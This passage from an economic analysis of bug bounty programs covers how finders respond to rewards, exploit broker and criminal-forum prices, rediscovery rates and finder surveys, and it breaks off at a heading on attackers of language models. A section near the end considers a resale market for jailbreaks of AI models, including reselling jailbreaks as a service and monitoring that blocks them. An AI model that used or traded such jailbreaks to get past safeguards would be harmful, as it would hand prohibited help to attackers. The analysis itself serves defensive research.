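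Six months is also a short time. Total findings kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit findings seemed to taper off later in the year, possibly because finders had already reported the easier ones. By then the comparison was less reliable because other companies had raised their rewards and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programs.

The main results describe human effort in 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws were widely used, so they serve better as a baseline than as a forecast. If such tools make it much easier to find and write up flaws, casual finders could respond to pay quite differently, as the later surge in AI-written reports suggests.

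### The low elasticity on HackerOne

A much larger set of programs shows the same weak response overall. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations, from August 2014 to January 2020, of HackerOne programs that had received over 50,000 valid reports in total. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program and concluded that money is not the main motive for most finders.

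The median program in the data received four valid reports a month, and the median bounty was about $367. In the main estimates, doubling the bounty is associated with about half an extra report a month. If the developer also pays the doubled rate for the four reports it would have received anyway, each extra report costs it roughly $3,400. Most of the raise goes to people who would have reported for less, which is again the problem with a flat bounty.

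Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they could not control for severity. Severe flaws pay more and take longer to find, so a month with a high average bounty may be one with a few serious reports rather than many minor ones. The regression would then make high pay look ineffective.

The estimated effect of bounties may also be biased in the same direction for another reason. Sridhar and Ng took steps to separate cause from effect for the number of new programs and the time taken to fix flaws, but not for the bounty. If companies raise rewards because they are getting fewer reports, high rewards and low report counts will occur together even if higher rewards attract more reports. The model controls for a program's age, which removes some of this bias, but companies can also raise rewards when reports fall for other reasons.

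Sridhar and Ng's results do not conflict with Google's. The elasticity for all findings at Google, 0.21, is nearly the same as their estimate for HackerOne. The large responses appear only when rare, valuable findings are separated from the rest, which Sridhar and Ng could not do with their data.

The total can hide such a response. Suppose a program receives 40 findings a month, one of them top-tier, and the elasticity is 5 for top-tier findings and 0.1 for the other 39. After a 50 percent raise, top-tier findings go from 1 to 3.5 a month and the others from 39 to about 41. The total rises by 11 percent, an overall elasticity of 0.22. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that finders hardly respond to pay, even though top-tier findings more than tripled.

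HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that, in their experience, newcomers eager for exposure care little about bounty size, while the best hackers, who have more opportunities, respond to it more. Mårten Mickos, then the company's chief executive, was less worried about the effect on small firms. He noted that hackers need at least two or three years to build a strong reputation, so a firm with a modest budget can still attract those who are building one. These hackers may be enough for ordinary flaws, but a developer that needs a very difficult flaw found now has less reason for reassurance, because few people can find it.

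Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports without tracking who sent them, so their HackerOne estimates do not show whether casual finders crowded out skilled ones. Their model also explains less than 4 percent of the variation in monthly reports, or about 39 percent once it allows for fixed differences between programs.

### Finders who move on

A finder's outside option may be another bounty rather than a sale. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 open programs on HackerOne with data up to February 2016. They found that the number of findings typically peaks within weeks of a launch and then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a program receives about 40 percent as many findings in its tenth month as in its first.

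Their explanation is that each finder brings a particular set of skills and habits, and exhausts them fairly quickly on any one target. Within a single program, they estimated how three quantities change with *k*, the number of flaws a finder has found there:

- The chance of finding the *k*-th flaw falls as *k*^−1.85.
- The total reward earned by then grows as *k*^1.40.
- The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore falls as *k*^−0.45.

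Rewards increase as flaws become harder to find, but not by enough to make up for the falling odds of finding them. By the tenth flaw, the total reward is about 25 times what it was at the first, but the chance of getting that far is about 70 times smaller, so the expected payoff is about a third as large.

For someone who works across many programs, however, total rewards grow as *k*^1.24 and the chance of another find falls only as *k*^−1.05, so the expected payoff rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. A finder who cares about income should therefore work on many programs. These estimates leave out the effort of searching, which Maillart and colleagues could not observe. Moving to a new program means learning a new system, so the advantage may be smaller than estimated.

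Finders seem to move to new programs when they open. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest regression, each program launched in a given month is associated with about 1.2 fewer reports for each existing program. They expected older programs to lose the most reports, but newer ones lost more. Perhaps the finders most inclined to leave the older programs had already done so.

Using more data, including data from invited programs, Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programs. They suggested that the negative relationship Maillart and colleagues had found might reflect reverse causation, because companies may launch programs when they see that existing ones receive many reports. That would make launches and reports rise together, so it cannot easily explain a negative relationship. A better explanation may be that invited programs keep a steadier group of finders, or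 that HackerOne recruited new finders fast enough to supply the new programs.

In the 35 programs, finders mostly leave for better opportunities elsewhere. The data do not show whether skilled finders leave sooner than casual ones. If they do, an old program could receive fewer reports because its best finders have left, even though difficult flaws remain.

Maillart and colleagues recommend spending more on recruiting new finders than on keeping those who have already done well. They found that doubling the number of finders slightly more than doubles the number of findings. This is in tension with Gal-Or and colleagues' advice to keep an invited program small, which relies on the assumption that all experts are identical.

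However, the estimated benefit from additional finders is only a correlation. Programs with many flaws attract many finders, which would produce much the same pattern even if newcomers contributed little.

### Clear terms and the quality of the crowd

The wording of a program's policy also affects who joins. Jo (2020), in *Hackers' self-selection in crowdsourced bug bounty programs*, followed 156 open HackerOne programs from January 2015 to February 2019. Some policies detailed the rewards and the products covered, while others left most of this to the company's discretion. Because companies revised their policies, Jo could compare the same program under more and less detailed terms.

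Detailed terms brought in more reports. Programs received an average of 6.4 valid reports a month. Adding details of the rewards raised this by 1.6, and adding a section on scope raised it by 2.2. Part of the relationship may run the other way, if companies rewrite their policies in response to the number of reports. Jo therefore re-estimated the increases using outside events that could lead a company to change its policy, such as a takeover. The increases shrank to 0.9 and 1.6 reports.

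Average quality fell at the same time. HackerOne scores finders on their overall record, how often their reports are valid and how severe their findings are. When a program described its rewards in detail, all three average scores fell. The average score for overall record fell by about 500 points from a typical level of roughly 2,200. Describing the scope had no statistically significant effect on quality.

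A fall in the average could mean that skilled finders left or that less skilled ones joined. To tell which, Jo counted the reports from top hackers, those who ranked high on all three scores, and found no statistically significant change. The experts stayed, but their share was diluted as the crowd grew.

Jo interprets this as self-selection, in which vague terms discourage skilled finders less than novices, either because skilled finders are more confident of being paid or because they can work out what a company wants without instructions. Novices have more reason to hesitate before spending time on a report that may earn nothing. Jo concludes that a company looking for complex and severe flaws could leave its terms vague to select the best finders.

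The evidence does not fully support this advice. If the number of reports from top hackers does not change, vague terms save the company some triage but do not bring it more expert work. The company may also lose a few good reports from people without an established record, such as someone with a rare skill but no history on HackerOne, who would not count as a top hacker in these data. Jo could observe only valid reports, so the savings in triage are a plausible inference that the study did not measure.

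Jo's results also qualify the idea that cautious finders respond to predictable payment. More certainty about payment does attract more people, but on HackerOne it mostly attracted those with weaker records. Finders with very valuable flaws might respond differently because they have more to lose from a disputed grade, but a count of all reports from top hackers is too coarse to test this.

### Opening an invited program

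Developers can also choose finders directly. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analyzes more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. Among programs that never changed access type, 92 percent were invitation-only and the rest were open. The two types received about the same number of submissions in total, but invitation-only programs produced 59 percent of the new findings and 66 percent of the high-priority ones.

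The finders in invited programs had much stronger records. When they first submitted to a program, they had already made an average of 97 new findings, compared with 11 for finders in open programs. Their average earnings were $27,908, compared with $1,480. This is expected, since companies choose whom to invite partly on past results. An open program would not necessarily do better by becoming invitation-only, because the strongest finders have limited time and many invitations.

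Zrahia and colleagues then looked at 86 programs that switched from invited to open. They compared each program's path with that of programs that stayed invited, a method known as difference-in-differences. Before the switch, the two groups had shown similar trends. Opening a program added, in an average week:

- 23 submissions
- 6 new findings
- 10 finders who had not submitted to it before
- 7 duplicates

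Triage must have rejected the remaining ten or so extra submissions, so only about a quarter of the additional ones were useful to the company. Six extra findings a week is still a large gain for programs whose activity had been fading. Whether it justifies the extra triage depends on how serious the findings are, and the weekly estimates do not separate them by severity.

Much of the surge is temporary. Activity peaks after the opening, then returns to its earlier downward trend after three or four weeks. Over the longer run, the programs that opened still did better than those that stayed invitation-only. Each extra year a program waited before opening was associated with about two more new findings per week after the switch. Zrahia and colleagues therefore suggest starting with invited finders and opening up once their activity declines. But waiting also means that flaws the wider crowd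 would have found stay in the product longer.

One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose when to open. A company might open just after a major release, when there are more flaws to find, or alongside a publicity campaign. Similar trends before opening make the comparison more credible but cannot rule this out.

Finders in open programs have much weaker records on average, so opening a program probably lowers the average skill of its participants. The study does not establish whether the original invitees left, because its four weekly measures are totals for the whole program. These would look the same if every invitee stayed or if some left and newcomers more than replaced them. More duplicates reduce each finder's chance of being paid, which gives invitees a reason to leave. But the most successful finders on Bugcrowd already sent about 20 percent of their submissions to open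 programs, so openness alone does not keep them away. An open program can also reach skilled people whom the company failed to invite.

### The pandemic and the cost of duplicates

The COVID-19 pandemic also helps show what happens when the crowd grows, because it affected finders from outside, whereas a company usually changes its access rules or rewards for reasons connected with its own program. People who lost work or had more time at home had less valuable alternatives for their time, so bounty hunting became more attractive even at unchanged rewards. In earlier work, published in 2024, Zrahia and other co-authors treated the pandemic as an outside shock to Bugcrowd and found an influx of finders and a rise in duplicates.

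Zrahia and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. In their comparison of invited programs, duplicates per program tended to increase over the years, while new findings did not. They attribute this to growing numbers of finders and stronger competition on the platform. Only 18.5 percent of submissions to paying programs earned money, and of the 31,754 people who had ever submitted to Bugcrowd, only 17.5 percent had been paid.

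Duplicates reduce the expected payment for a valid report. Suppose 80 percent of valid reports are the first to describe a flaw, and an influx of finders lowers this to 60 percent. The expected payment falls by a quarter. To restore it, the developer would have to raise the bounty by a third, and the higher bounty might attract still more finders.

This pay cut should fall hardest on people who look for common flaws, because others are likely to find the same ones. People with unusual skills are rarely beaten to a finding. An influx of finders could therefore drive out casual participants and leave experts largely unaffected, as in the discouragement effect. But experts also report common flaws, especially early in a program, and may rely on that income while they look for harder ones. The rise in duplicates shows that competition increased, but not which finders gave up.

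Some indirect evidence suggests that earnings remained concentrated. The top 100 finders on Bugcrowd made nearly 23 percent of submissions and received 44 percent of the money, and the top ten received almost 14 percent. A program could gain thousands of casual participants and still depend on a few dozen people for its most valuable findings. If those people stopped reporting, the total number of reports would hardly change.

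### Inferring what finders withheld

All of these studies count only flaws that somebody reported, and very different situations can produce the same count.

Suppose two products each contain 100 severe flaws. Finders discover 10 in the first product and report them all. They discover 40 in the second but report only 10. Both developers then raise their rewards, and each receives 20 reports over the next period of the same length. For the first product, finders searched harder and discovered 20 flaws. For the second, they discovered 40 as before but reported half. The two developers have identical records, but finders know of 20 severe flaws in the second product that they chose not to report.

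Some of Google's 20 Tier 0 findings after July 2024 may have been flaws that finders already knew about but withheld because they thought the old reward was too low. Others may have come from new searching. Withheld flaws should produce an immediate burst of reports followed by a lull, while extra searching should produce a gradual climb. High-merit reports climbed gradually, which points towards searching. Tier 0 findings both jumped and climbed, then tapered off in 2025, which is consistent with both explanations.

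The jump would be expected if some finders had been holding flaws back, but also if experienced finders had returned to promising leads that weren't worth pursuing at the old bounty. There are too few findings for the timing to show which explanation is right. Reliable discovery dates would help, but a finder who had kept a flaw for a year would have little reason to admit it.

A raise also provides information only about flaws whose outside value lies between the old and new rewards. If reputation and reporting costs are small and acceptance is certain, a finder with a $60,000 outside offer would refuse a reward of $31,337 and accept one of $101,010. A finder with a $500,000 offer would refuse both and would not appear in the data. A high elasticity around $100,000 therefore does not show how rewards affect the reporting of flaws worth far more, and adverse selection would remove those flaws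 first.

Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in their general category, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, had suggested that criminals can easily make money from a flaw that exposes bank accounts, so its finder has a better alternative to reporting it. The pattern fits adverse selection, but Sridhar and Ng note that banks may also have fewer flaws because they spend more on security, and they treat the industry estimates as statistically uncertain.

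Duplicate reports might help a developer estimate how many flaws remain unreported. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A developer could do something similar with two independent groups of finders. If the first group reports 50 flaws and the second reports 40, with 20 in common, the second group has found 40 percent of the first group's flaws. This implies a total of about 100 flaws, of which 30 remain unreported, but only if the second group also found 40 percent of all flaws.

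The method works only if the flaws that finders report are typical of the rest. If the product contains another 100 flaws that every finder would rather sell, neither group reports them, so the overlap is still 20 and the estimate is still 100.

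## Market evidence on what flaws fetch elsewhere

A flaw that its finder sells elsewhere never enters the developer's records, but price lists, leaked invoices and occasional criminal cases from the trade give a rough idea of what the outside option in the reporting condition is worth. Other data show how often attackers and people who report flaws find the same ones.

### The other buyers

Governments buy flaws for spying and police work. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned and uneven compilation of court records, leaks and press reports, lists a US National Security Agency budget of $25.1 million for such purchases in 2013. It also lists a $900,000 payment from the FBI to the security firm Azimuth in 2016 for a way into an iPhone. These buyers usually want an exploit (working attack code) for a zero-day flaw (one the developer has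 not yet fixed).

Many buyers use brokers that specialise in exploits. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, sells to institutional clients. Kovacs reported that Operation Zero, in Russia, raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million and announced that the end user was "a non-NATO country". These brokers don't tell the developer about the flaw, because a fix would stop the exploit from working. But the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TrendAI, buys flaws in other companies' products and reports them to those companies. Criminals also buy flaws, often on forums that vet their members.

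### Broker lists and bounties

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces Crowdfense's price list as of early 2026 alongside prizes from Pwn2Own. In these contests, run by the Zero Day Initiative, finders attack fully updated products and the developers receive the flaws. A "full chain" is a set of flaws that together give control of a device.

| Target | Crowdfense offer | Pwn2Own prize, 2023–24 | Offer as a multiple of the prize |
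|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $5 million to $7 million | $150,000 to $250,000 | 20 to 47 |
| Chrome on a desktop, full chain | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 | 8 to 18 |
| Firefox, full chain | $300,000 | $85,000 to $200,000 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Escape from a VMware virtual machine | $500,000 | $150,000 to $250,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Windows, gaining higher privileges | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 | 1 to 3 |
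| Home router, remote control | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 | 2 to 17 |

The classes match only roughly. Crowdfense's phone prices, for instance, are for attacks that need no action from the victim. But the gap is widest for the most valuable targets, phones and Chrome, so the price a flaw fetches elsewhere seems to rise faster than the reward.

Some developers pay more than the contests do. According to ForkLog, Google's record payment in 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, about an eighth of what Crowdfense now offers. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would double its top award to $2 million for chains like those spyware companies use, and that bonuses could take it above $5 million. Few developers could afford to match that. ForkLog puts Google's total bounty payments in 2025 at about $17 million, enough to buy three Android chains at Crowdfense's price.

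TrendAI attributes the difference to secrecy. Crowdfense's clients pay for flaws that stay unpatched. The Zero Day Initiative gives up the value of that secrecy and offers finders public credit and an assurance that the flaw will be fixed. This explanation is hard to dispute, although TrendAI has a reason to stress it because it competes with the brokers.

### From the list price to the money received

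A list price is the most a broker will pay for the best possible submission. In the compilation of confirmed prices, actual payments were 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum. But a RAND Corporation study, quoted by blkstone (2017) in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, mentions a firm whose prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, another broker. Those may be the prices the firm charged its customers, though, which would be higher than what finders received.

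The best-documented sales are those of Peter Williams, a manager at Trenchant, a US contractor that makes hacking tools for the government and its allies. He stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian buyer, between 2022 and 2025. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, his contracts promised more than $4 million, but court documents confirm only upfront payments of more than $1.3 million.

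The buyer generally tested the code before paying the first instalment and owed the rest only if the code kept working. A $500,000 contract from June 2025 set an initial payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. Another deal required at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, so he had evidently lost control of where it went.

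The compilation misleadingly contrasts Operation Zero's $20 million offer with an average of about $162,000 per exploit, which it gets by dividing the $1.3 million by eight. The $1.3 million covers only upfront payments, and court records don't identify the components as complete phone chains. One $2 million contract did match a price the broker had advertised, so its price list was not pure publicity.

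A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reported. Someone who sells a flaw they found independently hasn't stolen anything and faces much less risk. But the United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, as described in Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, so an American who sells to the firm now risks prosecution even if they found the flaw themselves.

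Lawful sales have similar terms. Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it bought a Flash exploit from a Russian finder for $45,000, half at once and the rest in two monthly payments. The deal was non-exclusive, so the finder could sell the exploit again. The company paid $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit after the seller asked for $150,000. Agents who introduce sellers to buyers charge about 15 percent.

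Even the same exploit can attract very different offers. One US agency offered $10,000 for a Linux exploit from Miller, whose account of selling exploits illustrated Arrow's paradox. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version. Miller eventually got $50,000.

These conditions can greatly reduce the value of a large offer. Suppose a broker advertises $1 million and has a 50 percent chance of accepting the exploit as reliable. It pays 60 percent on acceptance and the rest if the exploit survives for a few months, as 70 percent of accepted exploits do. After an agent's 15 percent commission, the seller receives $374,000 on average. A guaranteed bounty of $400,000 would be worth more, even before the seller considers legal risk or the work of turning a flaw into a dependable exploit, which took a median of 22 days in the RAND study.

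A finder without contacts may get far less. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an underground advertisement for a claimed iPhone chain at $17,000 for exclusive rights, or from $900 for a shared copy. Crowdfense offers several hundred times that exclusive price for the most powerful iPhone chains. The advertisement may well be fraudulent, and buyers who suspect fraud will discount even a genuine exploit. The discount was smaller in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026), which records a $50,000 listing for a type of exploit that brokers have priced at $100,000 to $500,000.

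### Prices on a criminal forum

Ordinary criminals pay much less than governments. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) provides the most detailed price data. Allodi took about six months to gain admission to a Russian forum and then examined its advertisements from 2010 to 2017. The sample contains 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Java software. Prices ran from about $150 to $8,000, with a median of roughly $2,000. Allodi compares these prices with Google's bounties for Chrome, most of which were then $1,000 or less.

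The exploits in the sample were for flaws that were already public, so the comparison doesn't show that criminals were outbidding Google for fresh flaws. Half of the new exploits sold on their own appeared at least 75 days after the flaw was disclosed. A finder could have collected a bounty long before somebody else wrote and sold the exploit. The forum price is also what one buyer pays, and a seller may have many buyers.

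Zero-days sold poorly there. In a preliminary sample of 19 advertisements, the only one for a zero-day drew 44 replies but showed no sign of a sale. Of the nine that gave a flaw's public identification number, five showed evidence of trade. A buyer could look up the number and check that the flaw allowed what the seller promised. Naming a public flaw reveals no secret, so these sellers avoided Arrow's paradox, which a zero-day seller could not escape.

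The forum had other protections against lemons. Administrators vetted new members and banned cheats, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the deal is complete. These arrangements suited a trade in known flaws. Such a trade implies that this kind of criminal often uses the same flaws that bounty programs collect, but later, against people who haven't installed the fix. Faster updates would reduce these attacks, but higher bounties do little to prevent them.

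### How often two people find the same flaw

No fix exists for the zero-days that governments hold, so reporting by other finders removes them only if those finders happen upon the same flaws. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public.

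After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

The RAND figures may be too low, because the study would not have counted a second government's discovery of a flaw if that government kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life nearer to one year, based on his own experience.

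Public bug trackers show higher rates of duplicate discovery. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, presents the RAND results beside Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris's count of duplicate reports. In that count, more than one party had found 10.1 percent of the sampled flaws overall, with rates of 6.2 percent in Chrome, 17.1 percent in Firefox, 21.9 percent in Android and 2.4 percent in the encryption library OpenSSL.

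In a larger study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed over 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Other people rediscovered around 9 percent of the flaws in released versions, even though developers fixed them in an average of 74 to 81 days. That rediscovery rate is about ten times RAND's 90-day rate.

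Part of the difference comes from how each study counts, since a duplicate report reaches a tracker at once, but RAND can record a rediscovery only after the private flaw becomes public. The rest may be a selection effect, because trackers contain flaws people chose to report, including many easy ones, while the RAND data contain flaws skilled people chose to keep. If kept flaws are harder to find, duplicate rates in a bounty program will overstate how quickly the program exhausts a broker's stock. All these data predate the wide use of AI to find flaws, and the overlap could rise if many people run the same models on the same code.

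Atefi and colleagues also looked for signs that finders were saving flaws from test versions until release to earn more. There is little support for this, because neither company's reward policy paid more for flaws in released versions. Rediscoveries in released versions did cluster in the first days after a report, as they would if finders had been withholding flaws.

### What attackers used

A more direct test is to compare the flaws that attackers exploited with those that outsiders reported. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

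| Characteristic | Exploited flaws | Outsiders' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, in a released version | 100% | 78.9% |
| Chromium, high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Firefox, in a released version | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| Firefox, critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

Attackers concentrate on released versions because that is what their victims use. The difference in severity is more informative, because it suggests that a count of reports includes many flaws that attackers would never have bothered with. But the types of programming error overlapped considerably. One kind of memory error was the most common among exploited flaws in both browsers, and the most or second most common among outsiders' reports. In Firefox, attackers most often hit a component that outsiders rarely reported on.

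These percentages are rough because the sample contains so few exploited flaws, and it includes only detected attacks. They also describe categories rather than individual flaws, and two people studying the same component can find different flaws. The comparison supports paying finders to look where attackers look, but it can't show what share of attackers' flaws a bounty would have caught.

### Whether to outbid the brokers

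In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw at six-figure prices and give them to developers. Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer at HackerOne, argued against this in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. She reasoned that offensive buyers can spend more than defenders, and that a public offer at their prices would lead programmers and testers to quit, because they could earn more from a couple of flaws a year than from their salaries. Nobody would be left to fix the flaws they found. Brokers' prices don't have this effect because the work is secret, sellers can't take public credit, and many hackers refuse to sell to certain buyers.

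Moussouris preferred to reward tools that make searching more efficient, so that defenders find more of the flaws attackers already hold. In a simulation she developed with researchers at MIT and Harvard, tools worked better than adding more people, especially for mature software. The simulation relied partly on her own inputs and is weaker evidence than a record of what happened after a program raised its prices.

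When Google raised its bug bounties in 2024, the number of first-time reporters did not increase significantly. This is some evidence that higher bounties don't attract a rush of new testers, but Google's products are mature and hard to break. Moussouris worried most about immature software, where a good tester could find many flaws quickly.

Frei and Rochford (2021), in *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort*, revived the idea of buying flaws at scale, mainly to cover open-source projects and small companies that cannot afford bounties. They calculated that buying 81 percent of the medium-to-critical flaws published in 2020, at $50,000 to $250,000 each, would have cost about $1.7 billion. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, as they assumed, reducing it by 0.5 percent would save $5 billion. But some estimates of that cost are as low as $100 billion, in which case the program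 would have to reduce cybercrime by 1.7 percent to break even.

The calculation assumes a fixed number of flaws, but such prices would bring in more, and Frei and Rochford acknowledge that some programmers plant flaws to sell later. Most of the money would go to people who already report flaws for less. A price of $250,000 would not attract anyone with a phone exploit chain worth millions, but it would easily beat the $100,000 Crowdfense offers for flaws in corporate firewalls, which TrendAI considers underpriced for the access they give spies. Buying flaws at scale therefore looks more promising for firewalls than for phones.

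Both sides' arguments depend on how many flaws remain. As Geer recognised, buying flaws drains the attackers' supply only if flaws are scarce. The low rediscovery rate that RAND found could mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case buying one barely reduces the supply, or that they are few but very hard to find. Zrahia scored government purchases against support for bounty programs and preferred supporting the programs, partly because they are easy to join, but based the scores on personal judgement.

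### Whether jailbreaks have a resale market

There is little evidence on jailbreak prices. Crowdfense's list, Allodi's forum data and the compilation of confirmed sales all concern conventional software, so they are not evidence of what a jailbreak would fetch. Finders have at least one defensive buyer other than the developer. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs the 0din program, which pays outsiders for flaws in other companies' AI models. Underground sales are harder to assess, and the best available guide is how jailbreaks differ from the exploits brokers buy.

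A jailbreak that is a piece of text can be very easy to copy. A buyer can resell it minutes later, and the seller cannot prove that nobody else has it. Software exploits have this problem too. In *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, Google's threat researchers found several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers using the same iPhone exploit chain. But those exploits need upkeep, which gives buyers a reason to keep paying the original seller. A jailbreak seller could keep the method secret by running requests for customers. Sellers on the forum Allodi studied similarly rented out servers loaded with exploits.

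Jailbreaks also lose value faster than software exploits once they are exposed. Software exploits can remain useful after a fix because many people update late, and on the forum Allodi studied, Microsoft and Adobe exploits held their prices well as they aged. A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak for every user at once. Attackers must also send each attempt through the company's servers, where monitoring may catch it, so using a jailbreak can get it blocked.

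The chance that a jailbreak will be blocked can have a large effect on its price. If a jailbreak earns its user $2,000 a day and has a 10 percent chance of being blocked each day, it will last ten days on average and earn $20,000. If the daily chance is 0.5 percent, it will last 200 days on average and earn $400,000. A method that works on several companies' models is worth more because it has more potential buyers and still works on the other models after one company fixes its own, though more companies also have a chance to notice it.

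Buyers also have alternatives, since they want the forbidden answer and don't care which jailbreak produces it. A free method or a less protected model will often do. TrendAI's analysis of a hacker's computer, leaked in 2025, found heavy use of AI services to translate code between programming languages and help with debugging. These requests look much like ordinary programming, so a model may answer them without a jailbreak. One computer can't represent all attackers, but if others use AI in similar ways, demand for jailbreaks could be weaker than their danger suggests.

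Rapid loss of value matters least to a buyer who needs forbidden help only once, such as instructions for a weapon. That buyer might pay a great deal for a universal jailbreak that works for a single afternoon. The buyer and seller would still have to find and trust each other, and many finders would refuse the legal and moral risk of selling at any price.

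## Surveys and interviews on what makes finders join, report or leave

Whether finders sell a flaw or join a bounty program depends on more than the price the flaw would fetch. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 finders in 2019 to list everything that affected their bounty work. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, asked a second group of 159 to rate each one, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

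The steps on a rating scale may not be equally far apart, so Akgul and colleagues used only the order in which each person placed the factors. From these orderings they estimated a "worth" for every factor. The chance that a finder puts one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of both worths. Worths can be compared only within the same list.

| Benefit of bounty work | Worth | Difficulty of bounty work | Worth |
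|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing replies | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions on reports | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | Poor support from the platform | 0.079 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | Duplicates | 0.078 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | Limits on publication | 0.041 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | Legal threats | 0.028 |

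Money is finders' strongest motive, narrowly ahead of learning. A finder would rank it above learning 53 percent of the time and above reputation 80 percent of the time.

The low score for reputation is surprising, since reputation is a substitute for cash in the economic models. The survey may understate its importance. Career prospects were a separate item, with a worth of 0.091, and someone who wants a reputation in order to get a job could reasonably rate the job higher. Five interviewees also said that a good reputation brings access to invite-only programs.

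Other surveys differ on the role of money. Route Fifty's *What drives white-hat hackers?* (2020) reported that nearly 3,500 Bugcrowd users surveyed by the company were motivated by flexible hours and better skills, not pay. Akgul and colleagues regard such platform surveys as marketing that nobody has independently checked, and a company that sells bounty programs does benefit if clients believe finders work cheaply. A newer survey of 386 security professionals, *From breakers to builders* (2025), attributes finders' attitudes to curiosity and exposure to the field. It measures intentions, so it is weak evidence of what people actually report.

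### Complaints about the handling of reports

The two difficulties that finders rated worst both arise after they report a flaw. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's evaluation of a report, usually over its severity, its validity or whether it was a duplicate. Five suspected companies of tricking finders out of their pay. One described programs that ask for more information, fix the flaw, lower its severity rating and then stop answering.

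A finder who expects this treatment will discount the program's advertised reward. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential flaw, to avoid an argument about scope. Another said that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive when a program is frustrating to deal with. These remarks are too few to estimate how often finders withhold flaws, but they are direct evidence, which the program data lack, that poor treatment can leave a flaw unreported.

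Finders also differed in which rewards mattered to them. Three specialists in severe flaws wanted large rewards for those flaws and cared less about the rest. Three others looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they didn't expect to find anything critical. This fits what happened after Google raised its rewards, when veterans turned to harder targets.

### Motives beyond the reach of a bounty

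Eight interviewees said something mattered more to them than money. One looked for programs that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there. Another reported flaws regardless of payment and said, "I just want to make companies secure." A higher bounty gives these people little reason to change what they do. It also does nothing for someone who likes choosing their own hours, unless it lets them leave another job. Five interviewees said uncertain income kept them from hunting full time.

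Some skilled people never join bounty programs. For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people from groups that are underrepresented in security work, most of them women. Seven had never taken part in one, including two self-described experts with 20 and 21 years of experience. The interviews don't establish why each of the seven stayed out, but five participants said uncertainty over whether a program would acknowledge a flaw put them off. One had joined a program that promised payment and then reclassified the flaw as merely "informational".

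Eight participants described sexism directed at them or someone close to them, and three avoided the hacking community because of bad experiences or fear of rejection. Five had trouble affording training. A bounty pays only after a success, so raising it doesn't help someone who can't afford to learn. This is self-selection rather than adverse selection, but a program that relies on whoever turns up will still miss what these people could have found.

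### People who attack language models

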